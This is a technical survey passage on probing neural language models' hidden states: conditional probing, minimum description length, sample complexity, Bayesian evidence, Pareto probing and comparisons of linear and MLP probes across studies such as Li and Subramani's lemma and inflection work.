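For an unrestricted reader, baselined and conditional probing are the same if the hidden state determines the baseline, because adding the baseline tells that reader nothing new. For a linear probe they can differ, since the word may be hard to read from the hidden state. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

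$$\text{conditional} - \text{baselined} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B, R)$$

which is the amount that the word vector adds for a reader who already has the hidden state.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on English text, with the network's input vectors as the baseline. The table shows the results in bits for ELMo's two contextual layers.

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
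|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, finer English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment of the sentence | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

On the 17 tags, layer 2 scores 0.04 bits lower than layer 1 with baselined probing and 0.02 bits lower with conditional probing, so about half of the gap was information that the word vector could supply. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that layer 1 had an advantage because word identity is easier to read from it. Layer 1 still scores higher, though, whereas layer 2 had the higher selectivity.

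The change was clearer in RoBERTa, which has 12 contextual layers. With baselined probing, information about parts of speech declined in the later layers. With conditional probing, it persisted much deeper into the network, so the decline came mostly from losing information that the input vectors already contained. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but did not change the pattern for named entities and sentiment.

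The differences in the ELMo table are small enough that estimation error matters. The conditional score should never be below the baselined one, because a probe that gets both vectors can ignore the word vector. But for sentiment in layer 1, the conditional score is 0.17 and the baselined score is 0.18. Rounding or imperfect training could explain this and also some of the 0.02-bit differences elsewhere.

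Conditional probing also doesn't isolate what the network learned from context. If the baseline in the two-bit example is the two separate bits and the hidden state is their exclusive or, a linear probe gains a full bit from the hidden state, even though an unrestricted probe could compute that bit from the baseline. Similarly, a later layer could rearrange the word vector's information about a word's usual part of speech so that a linear probe can decode it better. The RoBERTa result shows that later layers retain information that a linear probe can use but can't get from the input vectors. Some of that information could come from such a rearrangement rather than from the surrounding words.

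### What "present" and "accessible" mean

Under these definitions, a property is *present* in a hidden state if their mutual information is above zero, regardless of whether any probe can decode it. A probe that predicts held-out labels better than the label frequencies do, by more than chance could explain, is evidence that the property is present, but a failed probe cannot establish that it is absent. For example, the words that Conneau and colleagues' probe failed to identify from a trained LSTM's sentence vector might still have been present in it.

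The claim that a transformer's contextual layer contains information about a property is very weak. If the hidden state identifies the text, it contains everything that can be worked out from the text, including the topic, the number of vowels and whether the number of words is prime. This is true even if the network is untrained or doesn't represent these properties in a useful form.

A property is *accessible* to a probe family to the extent that the layer contains information about it that the family can use. A claim such as "part of speech is accessible in layer 5" is therefore incomplete unless it names the family. High linearly usable information means that some weighted sums of the coordinates predict the property well. High usable information for an MLP probe can occur in that case, but also when the layer contains only features that the probe must combine nonlinearly to predict the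 property. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about the form in which a network encodes a property, to be justified on grounds other than the probe's score. That seems right, because the definition doesn't determine which family to use, and choosing the largest one gives mutual information again.

Usable information depends on the best function in the family, no matter how many labelled examples it would take to find that function. If an MLP probe is wide enough to store a label for every word, the measure counts those memorised labels as usable information, so it doesn't resolve Hewitt and Liang's worry about memorisation. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) made a related criticism of the 2020 analysis by Pimentel and colleagues. They note that with unlimited data and computation, there would be no reason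 to use a pretrained network.

One proposal is to measure how much a reader can predict after seeing a given number of examples, starting from specified prior beliefs. This information can be negative if the reader's beliefs are wrong. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but the reader initially expects them to match with probability two thirds. Seeing one coin then raises the reader's average loss on the other from 1 bit to 1.085. As the number of examples grows, and under some technical conditions, the measure converges to usable information for the family of functions that the reader considers possible. With a few thousand labelled words, as in the Marathi and Tamil experiments, a probe may be far from that limit.

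## Measures that vary the probe's complexity or its training data

The definition of usable information assumes unlimited labelled examples, but an actual probe trains on a limited number. Its score depends on that number as well as on the probe family. Instead of reporting a single score, researchers can plot the probe's loss against the amount of training data or the probe's complexity. If the curves for two layers cross, their ranking depends on the amount of data or the complexity used for the comparison. Zhang and Bowman found such a crossing between their best autoencoder and an untrained LSTM.

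Early studies reduced the training data or the probe's size by hand until the probe scored clearly higher on trained networks than on random networks, and on real labels than on random labels. Later measures are meant to summarise how the probe's performance changes with its complexity or amount of training data.

### Codelength

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a communication problem. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states of $n$ words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With $k$ classes and no other knowledge, each label takes $\log_2 k$ bits. If they shared a trained probe, she could encode each label in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives that label. The total would be the probe's cross-entropy loss summed over all the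 labels.

But Bob can't have trained the probe, because he doesn't have the labels. Alice therefore has to convey the probe too, and codelength includes the cost of doing so. The online code conveys it indirectly:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure, and divide the words into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block at $\log_2 k$ bits each.
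3. Both train a probe on those labels. They have agreed on every detail, so their probes are identical, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block.
4. They train again on all the labels sent so far, and continue until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_s$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_s$ labels, the codelength is

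$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 k \;-\; \sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_s}(z_i \mid h_i)$$

In practice, the researcher trains an ordinary probe on larger and larger portions of the data, each time measuring its loss on the next portion, and adds up these losses without actually sending any data.

Suppose there are 100 labels with two classes, in blocks of 10, 40 and 50, and two representations to compare.

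| Block | Labels | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Second | 40 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.6 | 24 |
| Third | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 |
| All | 100 | | 28 | | 44 |

The probes predict the final block equally well, so a test on that block alone would not distinguish A from B. The codelengths differ by 16 bits because a probe learns the task from 10 labels with A but needs 50 with B.

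The result depends on how the data is divided into blocks. With two blocks of 50 labels, both representations would have the same codelength, $50 + 10 = 60$ bits. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks, ending at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling up to 100% of the data. This measures the early part of the curve in detail, although half the labels are still in the last block.

The variational code conveys the probe directly. Alice and Bob start from a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the probe's weights that they choose before seeing any labels. Training produces a second distribution $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that need exact values and wide for the others. The codelength is

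$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(z_i \mid h_i)$$

The KL term is the code length of the weights, and the other term is the code length of the labels given the weights. If a weight can vary widely without harming the predictions, $\beta$ can stay close to $\alpha$ for that weight, which then adds almost nothing to the total. In the online code, learning adds length in the early blocks, where the probe still predicts badly. The online code is easier to use because the probe and its training stay the same, whereas the variational code needs a Bayesian probe with its own loss function.

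### Codelength on real and random labels

Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task with random labels. They trained an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo. Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's word vectors before any context is added. Codelengths are in thousands of bits (kbits). A code that treated all 45 tags as equally likely would need about 5,100 kbits.

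| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Online, real | Online, control | Variational, real | Variational, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracy is only 5.6 points lower on random labels than on real tags, but the online code is more than five times as long. Layers 1 and 2 have nearly the same accuracy on real tags, but the code is shorter for layer 1. However, the difference between the control and real codelengths is larger for layer 2, as selectivity was, so comparing the layers by this difference would again rank layer 2 above layer 1.

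On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random control labels than on the real ones, but the codelength is still shorter for the real ones. Voita and Titov take this to mean that codelength is correct and accuracy is not, which seems too strong. Once learned, the control labels are more predictable from layer 0, because each word type has one vector and one control label, whereas its real tag can depend on context. The control code is longer because the probe has to learn thousands of arbitrary labels. With enough additional text, learning them would account for only a small part of the total codelength, and the control code could well become the shorter one.

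The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs. Voita and Titov used a prior that favors switching off whole units during training. On layer 1, 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the two hidden layers remained for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random tags. Hewitt and Liang had to try different widths to find how small a probe would suffice.

Voita and Titov found that codelength was more stable than accuracy when they changed the probe's size or the random seed. They tried ten probes with one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units in each. On layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on random labels than on the real tags, but the random labels always had the longer codes. On layer 1, the online codelength of the real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kbits. For random labels it ranged from 477 to 790 kbits, always longer than for the real tags. Changing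 the random seed could reverse which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy (97.48% against 97.31% with one seed, 97.38% against 97.48% with another), but not which had the shorter codelength. None of the ten probes was linear, so these results don't show whether codelength would also be stable between linear and neural-network probes.

A second experiment compared trained ELMo with a version in which random matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0. On another tagging dataset, accuracy from layer 1 was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one, and the online codelengths were 192 and 294 kbits. Voita and Titov report that context helps the random network at most half as much as it helps the trained one. This is true for layer 1 when the benefit is measured by the online compression ratio, which is how many times shorter the code is than one that treats all tags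 as equally likely. Measured in bits, the random network gets more than half the benefit, since layer 0 needs 462 kbits and the random network saves 168 kbits compared with the trained network's 270.

The two codes usually agreed. In this experiment, the variational code was shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2 on all seven tasks, while the online code was slightly shorter for layer 2 on named entities and relations between entities. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code for layer 2 was even slightly longer with the trained network than with the random one.

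### Aiming for a loss instead of a dataset size

Voita and Titov varied the probe and the seed but not the amount of data. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that codelength depends on how much data the researcher has. They plot the probe's expected loss on new data against the number $n$ of training examples. An ordinary probe score is the height of this curve at one value of $n$. Mutual information corresponds to its height with unlimited data and an unrestricted probe, and codelength is the area under the curve up to $n$. As $n$ grows, the early examples account for a smaller share of that area.

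Suppose more labels are added in the example with A and B, and after the hundredth label B's loss falls to 0.1 bits per label while A's stays at 0.2. Both codes reach 60 bits at 260 labels, and B's is shorter from then on. The ranking by codelength has reversed even though the representations are the same.

Whitney and colleagues describe a more extreme case with strings of $d$ bits, where the label indicates whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd. They compare two representations, the string itself and a single noisy bit that usually equals the label. The noisy bit is useful immediately, but more training data doesn't improve the predictions made from it. The string is useless at first, but once the training data contain $d$ linearly independent strings, a learner can solve for the secret positions and predict every label correctly. The noisy bit therefore scores better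 on small datasets and the string on large ones, whether the measure is accuracy or codelength.

The ranking also changed on real data, in a part-of-speech experiment with ELMo that used the same kind of probe as Voita and Titov's. Layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 examples, 12% shorter than layer 1's, but with 474,838 examples its code was 76% longer than layer 1's.

Whitney and colleagues therefore fix a target loss $\varepsilon$ instead of a dataset size. If $L(n)$ is the expected loss after training on $n$ examples, their two measures are

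$$\text{sample complexity} = \min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\} \qquad \text{surplus description length} = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\; L(n)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Sample complexity is the number of examples the probe needs to reach the target. Surplus description length is the loss above the target, summed over those examples. With a target of 0.2 bits, A needs 10 labels and B needs 50. A's surplus is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$ bits, and B's is $8 + 40 \times 0.4 = 24$ bits. Collecting more labels doesn't change any of these numbers.

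If no probe reaches the target, the researcher can report only a lower bound. This happened for all three ELMo layers with 461 examples and a target loss of 0.1. Whitney and colleagues see this as an advantage, because ranking the layers on so little data would be premature. With the larger dataset, probes reached the target at 237,967 examples on layer 1 and 474,838 on layer 2, but never on layer 0. These are the smallest dataset sizes tested that met the target, so fewer examples might be enough. Layer 2's surplus was more than two and a half times layer 1's, a much bigger difference than in ordinary codelength.

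The target can affect the ranking as much as the dataset size did. In the extended example, A ranks higher when the target is 0.2 bits. At 0.1 bits, B needs 100 labels and A never reaches the target. At 0.6 bits, the two tie. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the target, which is then at least known to be achievable. In practical work, the target can come from the application, such as the accuracy that a product needs. A study of what a layer encodes usually has no such requirement. The measures also depend on the probe and how it is trained.

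*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) raises the further problem that surplus description length requires effectively unlimited data and knowledge of the best achievable loss, which researchers rarely have. The paper's own measure instead subtracts the test loss that the trained predictor reached. For the original 100 labels and a test loss of 0.2 bits per label, this gives $28 - 20 = 8$ bits for A and $44 - 20 = 24$ for B, the same as before. Voita and Titov had used nearly the same subtraction to estimate how much of the online code's length describes the probe. The measure works with any dataset, but the test loss depends on the dataset's size, which brings back some of the dependence that Whitney and colleagues wanted to remove.

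### Bayesian evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, ask how probable the labels were before the probe learned from any of them. Given a type of probe $P$, with a prior over its weights, this probability is

$$p(z_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n}, P) = \int p(z_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta$$

The evidence for a probe, in the statistical sense, is the probability that its prior gives to the correct labels. It favours probes that are just flexible enough to produce those labels. For example, ten two-class labels have 1,024 possible arrangements. A very flexible probe whose prior makes them all equally likely gives the correct arrangement a probability of 1/1,024. A simpler probe that can produce only 16 arrangements, with equal probability, gives the correct one 1/16 if it is among the 16 and zero if it isn't.

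The evidence equals the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Its negative logarithm is therefore the length of an online code with one label per block, where each prediction is an average over all possible probe weights, and those that predicted the earlier labels better count for more. The variational code can never be shorter than this online code.

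Immer and colleagues estimated the evidence for linear probes and for MLP probes with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, then compared representations using the best probe for each. They argue that a single fixed probe could suit one representation better than another. On properties of words and of dependency links, the best probe for pre-trained vectors usually had a hidden layer, so they reject choosing linear probes for their simplicity. They also found that even a linear probe on BERT can overfit when its weight decay is too weak. FastText had higher evidence than multilingual BERT for tense and for every word-level property in Turkish, but BERT had higher evidence for dependency labels in every language.

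Immer and colleagues also report that random vectors never beat pre-trained ones, and they present this as an explanation for the puzzling high scores of random networks. But they used a new random vector for every token, so the vectors contained no information. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs were hard to beat because they preserved a lot of information about the words. Immer and colleagues did test vectors that identify only the word, but they did not test an untrained BERT.

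The evidence still depends on which architectures and priors the researcher includes. Immer and colleagues chose the strength of weight decay automatically, which removes one decision, but they assumed a width of 100 units and normally distributed weights.

### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, point out that anyone can make a probe look good under codelength by choosing a prior that favours it. They prefer to report accuracy and complexity separately. Three of them also worked on the paper that recommended always using the most accurate probe, and they still agree that accuracy alone measures facts about the sentence. But simplicity alone also gives odd results, with the simplest probes doing best on vectors that only identify the word, because word identity is the most useful clue to a tag.

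A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose probes with complexities of 10, 20 and 40 reach accuracies of 80%, 85% and 84%. The third is not optimal, because the second is simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form the Pareto frontier. The area under it, called the hypervolume, summarises the frontier in one number. This area would be infinite without an upper limit on complexity, so the researcher has to set a limit.

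Complexity has no single agreed scale, and the study used several. For linear probes, it used the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm. For MLP probes, it measured how well each architecture could memorise. The researchers shuffled the labels among the training tokens, trained the probe, and used its accuracy on those same tokens as its complexity. Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control task, every token has its own random label, so there is no pattern to generalise. This measure also works for linear probes, so both families can be shown on one plot. Ferreira and colleagues' software instead uses the nuclear norm for linear probes and the number of parameters for MLP probes, so the two resulting curves can't be compared directly.

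The table gives the hypervolumes for part-of-speech tags in five languages, using multilingual BERT.

| Language | Nuclear norm: BERT | Nuclear norm: fastText | Rank: BERT | Rank: fastText | Shuffled labels: BERT | Shuffled labels: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
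| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Pimentel and colleagues emphasise the nuclear norm results. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, vectors that ignore context (fastText or vectors learned for each word) gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity. They conclude that these experiments provide no evidence that BERT contains more syntactic information.

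But the ranking depends on how complexity is measured. When rank is the measure, BERT also does better in Basque and Finnish, and fastText still leads only in Turkish. The nuclear norm depends on the units of the vectors. If every coordinate were twice as large, weights half the size would give the same predictions, and the probe would count as half as complex. This is a particular problem for the learned word vectors, which are trained together with the probe. As the study describes it, the penalty covers only the probe's matrix, so the vectors can grow while the matrix shrinks, which may partly explain their success with "simple" probes.

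Ferreira and colleagues also warn that a vector with fewer coordinates can reach its best accuracy with a simpler probe and therefore look better than a larger one. They recommend comparing vectors of the same size where possible, and trusting a difference more if it holds across a wide range of probe complexities.

Pimentel and colleagues attribute the small differences mostly to the tasks. A table that returns each word's most frequent tag in the training data was 86% accurate in English, and a similar table for dependency labels was 68% accurate. They therefore turned to full dependency parsing, in which the probe finds the head of every word. Their parser had no layers that could use the context, so any information about context had to come from the vectors.

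When complexity was measured with shuffled labels, the English hypervolume for parsing was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, compared with 0.79 for BERT and 0.75 for fastText on tagging. BERT also scored higher on parsing in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but slightly lower in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). A fixed random vector for each word, which encodes only the word's identity, scored 0.39 on English parsing, so fastText was hardly better on this task.

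A task that depends on context is suitable for studying how a network uses context. But Pimentel and colleagues judged the tasks partly by whether BERT did best, because they expected contextual vectors to contain more syntax. Results on a task chosen this way are weaker evidence for that expectation than results on a task chosen independently of it.

### Pruning the network instead of adding to it

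Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, use a subnetwork of BERT as the probe, setting some weights to zero and leaving the others at their original values. They train only the choice of which weights to keep and a small output classifier. Each choice takes one bit to encode, so the probe's complexity in bits is the number of choices. They compare this probe with an MLP that has one hidden layer, followed by the same kind of output classifier.

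The pruned network was more accurate than the MLP on all three tasks, with 93.4% against 90.3% on tagging and 86.9% against 76.7% on dependency parsing. The paper also reports that pruning finds less than the MLP in random networks, as a good probe should, but its table only partly supports this. Pruning scored lower in three of the six combinations of task and random network type. The clearest difference was for named entities in a fully random network, where pruning scored 30.8 and the MLP scored 53.3.

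Cao and colleagues also plotted accuracy against complexity, and the pruned network did better at every level. For tags and parsing it remained accurate with only 72 bits, while the MLP became much worse at around 20,000 bits. However, the 72 bits leave out the output classifier, which for tags is itself a linear probe. Keeping every weight would give an ordinary linear probe on BERT, and its complexity on this scale would still be only 72 bits. The simplest MLPs reduce the hidden state to one or two numbers before classifying it. They can therefore do worse than a probe with no hidden layer, so the comparison at low complexity is weak evidence about MLP probes in general.

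Pruning also changes the hidden states, because it sets weights to zero. A good score therefore shows that part of the network can compute the property, but not that the property was accessible in a layer of the original network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) later adapted the method to search for the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, and dropped the linear probe.

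## What comparisons of the two families have found

Most studies that train both kinds of probe on the same hidden states compare their accuracy, not their codelength or usable information. The MLP probe usually scores a few points higher or lower than the linear probe. Which one scores higher depends on how the network encodes the property, but also on how the researchers trained the probes and which labels they chose.

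In the early comparisons, the MLP probe usually scored somewhat higher, but the choice of probe rarely changed the overall pattern. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016) found this for word vectors in *Investigating Language Universal and Specific Properties in Word Embeddings*. Belinkov and colleagues found that a linear classifier was less accurate on their translation systems but showed similar trends, and Conneau and colleagues' logistic regression scored nearly as well as their MLP probe. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, found larger differences on a few tasks that were hard for linear probes, such as spotting grammatical errors. Hewitt and Liang's results on ELMo then suggested that such advantages might have come from memorisation.

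### Lemmas and inflections in 25 models

The broadest recent comparison is *Model Internal Sleuthing*, by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani, published in July 2026. It covers 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and six languages (English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish). The probes predict a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection. The English data have eight inflection categories, such as plural and past tense.

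The linear probe is a ridge regression, fitted to predict 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. It minimises squared error plus a small L2 penalty, and a formula gives the best weights without iterative training. The MLP probe has 64 hidden units and trains on cross-entropy for up to 100 passes through the data, stopping early if the validation loss stops improving. The two probes therefore differ in their loss function and training method as well as in whether they are linear.

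Both probes can decode inflection throughout the network. In English, the linear probe's accuracy was between 89.7% and 98.2% across all models and the five depths in the study's tables. Halfway through the network, the MLP probe's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the linear probe's for all 19 models with results for both. The linear probe was less accurate in Turkish, at 71.8% to 97.2%. *Tokenization and morphology in multilingual language models* (Dang, Raviv and Galke, 2025) also found that linear probes matched MLP probes on morphology.

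The two probes can differ on rare inflections with little effect on overall accuracy. Averaged over BERT-Base's layers, the linear probe recognised 75.9% of superlatives and the MLP probe 93.9%, but superlatives make up only 0.5% of the English words.

Lemmas show a different pattern. The table averages the study's English results over 20 models.

| Depth in the network | Linear accuracy | MLP accuracy | Gap in points | Models where the MLP is more accurate |
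|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 89.2 | 89.1 | −0.1 | 6 |
| One quarter | 84.0 | 88.7 | +4.7 | 13 |
| Halfway | 73.2 | 82.5 | +9.3 | 18 |
| Three quarters | 71.8 | 78.0 | +6.1 | 18 |
| Final layer | 66.2 | 58.0 | −8.2 | 7 |

Linear accuracy falls with depth in English, but not always in other languages. On Russian words in Qwen2.5-7B, it starts at 31.5%, rises to 96.0% a quarter of the way through the layers and ends at 69.6%. The low start probably comes from the tokenizer. The study uses the hidden state of a word's last piece, and at the input that state reflects only that piece, which might be an ending that many words share. In Turkish, linear accuracy also falls less than the paper's text suggests. The text describes a drop from 0.95 to 0.25, but the six models in the Turkish table average 0.75 at the final layer.

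### Are lemmas increasingly non-linear?

Li and Subramani conclude that lemma information becomes increasingly non-linear in deeper layers. The negative gap they report for lemmas does not contradict this, because they define the gap by selectivity (accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on random control labels), not accuracy alone. In the middle of the network, the MLP probe's selectivity for English lemmas was lower than the linear probe's in all 20 models, by 4.7 points on average, even though its accuracy was 9.3 points higher. Its accuracy on the control labels must therefore have been about 14 points higher. Li and Subramani suggest that some of the MLP's additional accuracy reflects memorisation and not linguistic structure.

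That distinction makes less sense for lemmas than for parts of speech. To predict a lemma, a probe mostly has to recognise a word and remember its label. The control task, which assigns each word form a random label, requires the same thing. In Chinese the two tasks are almost identical, because the data have nearly as many lemmas (11,184) as word forms (11,237). The linear probe's selectivity for Chinese lemmas is within 0.3 points of zero in nearly every case, but this would be expected even if the hidden states identified every lemma perfectly. Low selectivity for lemmas is therefore poor evidence that a probe has missed the real property.

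Selectivity can also make a failed probe look successful. The next table shows lemma results halfway through Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Words in the data | Lemmas in the data | Linear accuracy | MLP accuracy | Accuracy gap | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54,816 | 7,848 | 76.9 | 83.1 | +6.2 | −5.1 |
| Chinese | 44,166 | 11,184 | 84.4 | 79.5 | −4.9 | −0.6 |
| German | 84,710 | 24,140 | 81.1 | 82.0 | +0.9 | −3.8 |
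| French | 115,847 | 13,804 | 80.1 | 86.2 | +6.1 | −8.0 |
| Russian | 193,320 | 20,943 | 83.4 | 83.8 | +0.4 | −4.3 |
| Turkish | 20,881 | 3,776 | 87.8 | 63.9 | −23.9 | +12.5 |

Turkish is the only language with a positive selectivity gap. The MLP probe is 23.9 points less accurate than the linear probe on the real Turkish lemmas, and it is less accurate in all six models at all five depths. Its selectivity is higher only because it trails by even more on the control, where it scores 51.1% against the linear probe's 87.5%. The paper takes the gap as a sign that an MLP can extract more genuine signal from Turkish than a linear probe can, but these results are evidence of a badly trained or unsuitable MLP probe, not of non-linear encoding.

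### Whether 64 hidden units are enough

The rank limit is one possible reason for the MLP probe's failures. The MLP probe has to compute every lemma's score from 64 numbers, while a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B can use all 4,096 coordinates. The limit may be less severe than the lemma counts suggest, because lemmas that occur only once may have been excluded. The researchers split the data in a way that keeps class proportions equal, which isn't possible for those lemmas. Still, the number of classes must have been far above 64.

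An MLP probe with 64 units can nearly match a linear probe in favourable conditions. At the input of Pythia-6.9B, the MLP probe identified 97.6% of English lemmas, compared with 98.0% for the linear probe. Hidden states there hardly depend on context, so all occurrences of a word form have nearly the same vector. In deeper layers, context makes the vectors for each word form vary more, and the 64 units have to separate many overlapping groups. This could contribute to the sharp fall in the MLP probe's accuracy at the final layer, where the linear probe is more accurate for 13 of the 20 English models.

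But rank can't be the main explanation for Turkish, which has the fewest lemmas of the six languages and by far the largest shortfall. Turkish also has the least data, so the MLP probe may have had too few examples of each lemma. It may also have had too few training steps, since less data means fewer steps for a fixed number of passes, and early stopping may reduce them further. On the final layer of GPT-2 Small, the MLP probe identified only 7.5% of English lemmas, compared with 53.0% for the linear probe. That gap also looks more like failed training than a limit on what 64 units can represent. Training wider probes for longer would help to separate these explanations.

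The linear probe has a weakness of its own. Ridge regression can fail to separate classes that another linear probe would separate perfectly. Suppose three equally common classes, A, B and C, lie at $-1$, $0$ and $1$ on a line. Least squares with a constant term gives them the scores

$$s_A = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{x}{2}, \qquad s_B = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad s_C = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{x}{2}$$

B never has the highest score on its own, and even at $x = 0$ it only ties with the others. Statisticians call this problem masking. The scores $-2x-1$, $0$ and $2x-1$ are also linear but classify all three correctly, and logistic regression would find scores like these. Masking becomes more likely as the number of classes grows relative to the number of dimensions. It can also affect rare classes more than common ones, which would fit the results on superlatives.

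Some of the MLP's advantage on lemmas in the middle layers could therefore come from its cross-entropy loss instead of its hidden layer. The gap there was 14.3 points for BERT-Base, which has 768 coordinates, and 6.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, although it was largest (29.1 points) for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1,536. The study doesn't compare logistic regression with an MLP probe trained on the same loss, which would settle the question. Li and Subramani acknowledge that lemmas are harder to predict than inflections because there are many more of them. The results support the claim that this linear probe identifies lemmas less accurately in deeper layers, but they don't establish that the network stores lemmas in an increasingly non-linear form.

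### Speaking style, medical truth and time series

Comparisons beyond grammar have mostly found small gaps between linear and neural-network probes. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) probed four models that process speech in *Heard but Not Heeded*. The recordings contain the same sentences spoken in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering, so the probe can't predict the style from the words. The recordings had only four speakers, and each probe was trained on three and tested on the fourth.

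One study compared logistic regression with an MLP probe that had 256 hidden units, at 19 layers where the representation changes or accuracy peaks. The MLP's accuracy minus the linear probe's ranged from −4.1 to +0.4 points, with a mean of −1.0. At the peak for Qwen2.5-Omni, the linear probe scored 85.3% and the MLP probe 84.8%. This is good evidence that a standard MLP probe wouldn't have changed the study's conclusions about where style is accessible.

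Koduru and colleagues also draw the stronger conclusion that the linear probes are close to the ceiling of what can be decoded. An MLP probe with 256 units can represent any linear probe for seven classes. When it scores lower, training did not find a better solution that the MLP could represent, so its score can't be the ceiling. The MLP may have learned features specific to the three training speakers, and a different penalty or more speakers might raise its score.

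The results for one model, Chroma-4B, give another reason for caution. Linear accuracy fell from 85.3% in the audio encoder to 57.2% at the start of the next component probed, then recovered to 79.9% twelve layers later. The MLP probe's accuracy followed the same pattern. If that component received no other input about the speaker's style, the information must have been present at its start, even though both probes were less accurate there. The probes received only the average of the hidden states over time, and averaging could have removed or obscured the information.

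Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested whether a probe can detect false medical statements. They asked four language models with two to eight billion parameters whether an answer to an exam question was correct, and probed the hidden state at the last token of the question. An MLP probe with 128 hidden units did not meaningfully improve on logistic regression. Neither did a simpler linear probe that uses the direction from the average hidden state of false answers to that of true ones. This probe has no penalty to tune, so its success suggests that the linear result doesn't depend on careful regularisation.

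The MLP probe had little chance to do better in this comparison, however. The training set had 800 examples, a true and a false answer for each of 400 facts, which is too few for an MLP probe to learn a more complex boundary reliably. The researchers also ran the MLP probe at the layer where the linear probe had worked best, and another layer might have favoured the MLP.

A zero gap also doesn't mean that either probe has found a general representation of truth. When Mishra and colleagues applied the linear probe to two other collections of medical exam questions without retraining it, its AUC fell by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on the other. Within the original collection, its AUC fell by only about 0.03 on medical specialties it hadn't been trained on. Rewriting the second new collection's questions in the style of the original showed that question style didn't explain the fall there. The probe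 seems to have relied partly on features of the original dataset, perhaps including how its wrong answers were written. An MLP probe that performs equally well on the original data could be relying on the same features.

When researchers generate the data themselves, they can compare a linear probe with the best possible predictor instead of with an MLP probe. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) probed nine models that forecast time series. They created each series from a known rule, with parameters such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation, and trained a linear probe to predict the parameter from the model's hidden states. They then divided the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values by the correlation that an ideal observer would achieve from the same series when it is also given the rule, the noise level and the other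 parameters. Apart from sampling error, no probe can do better than this observer, so if the ratio is close to 1, an MLP probe could do only slightly better than the linear one.

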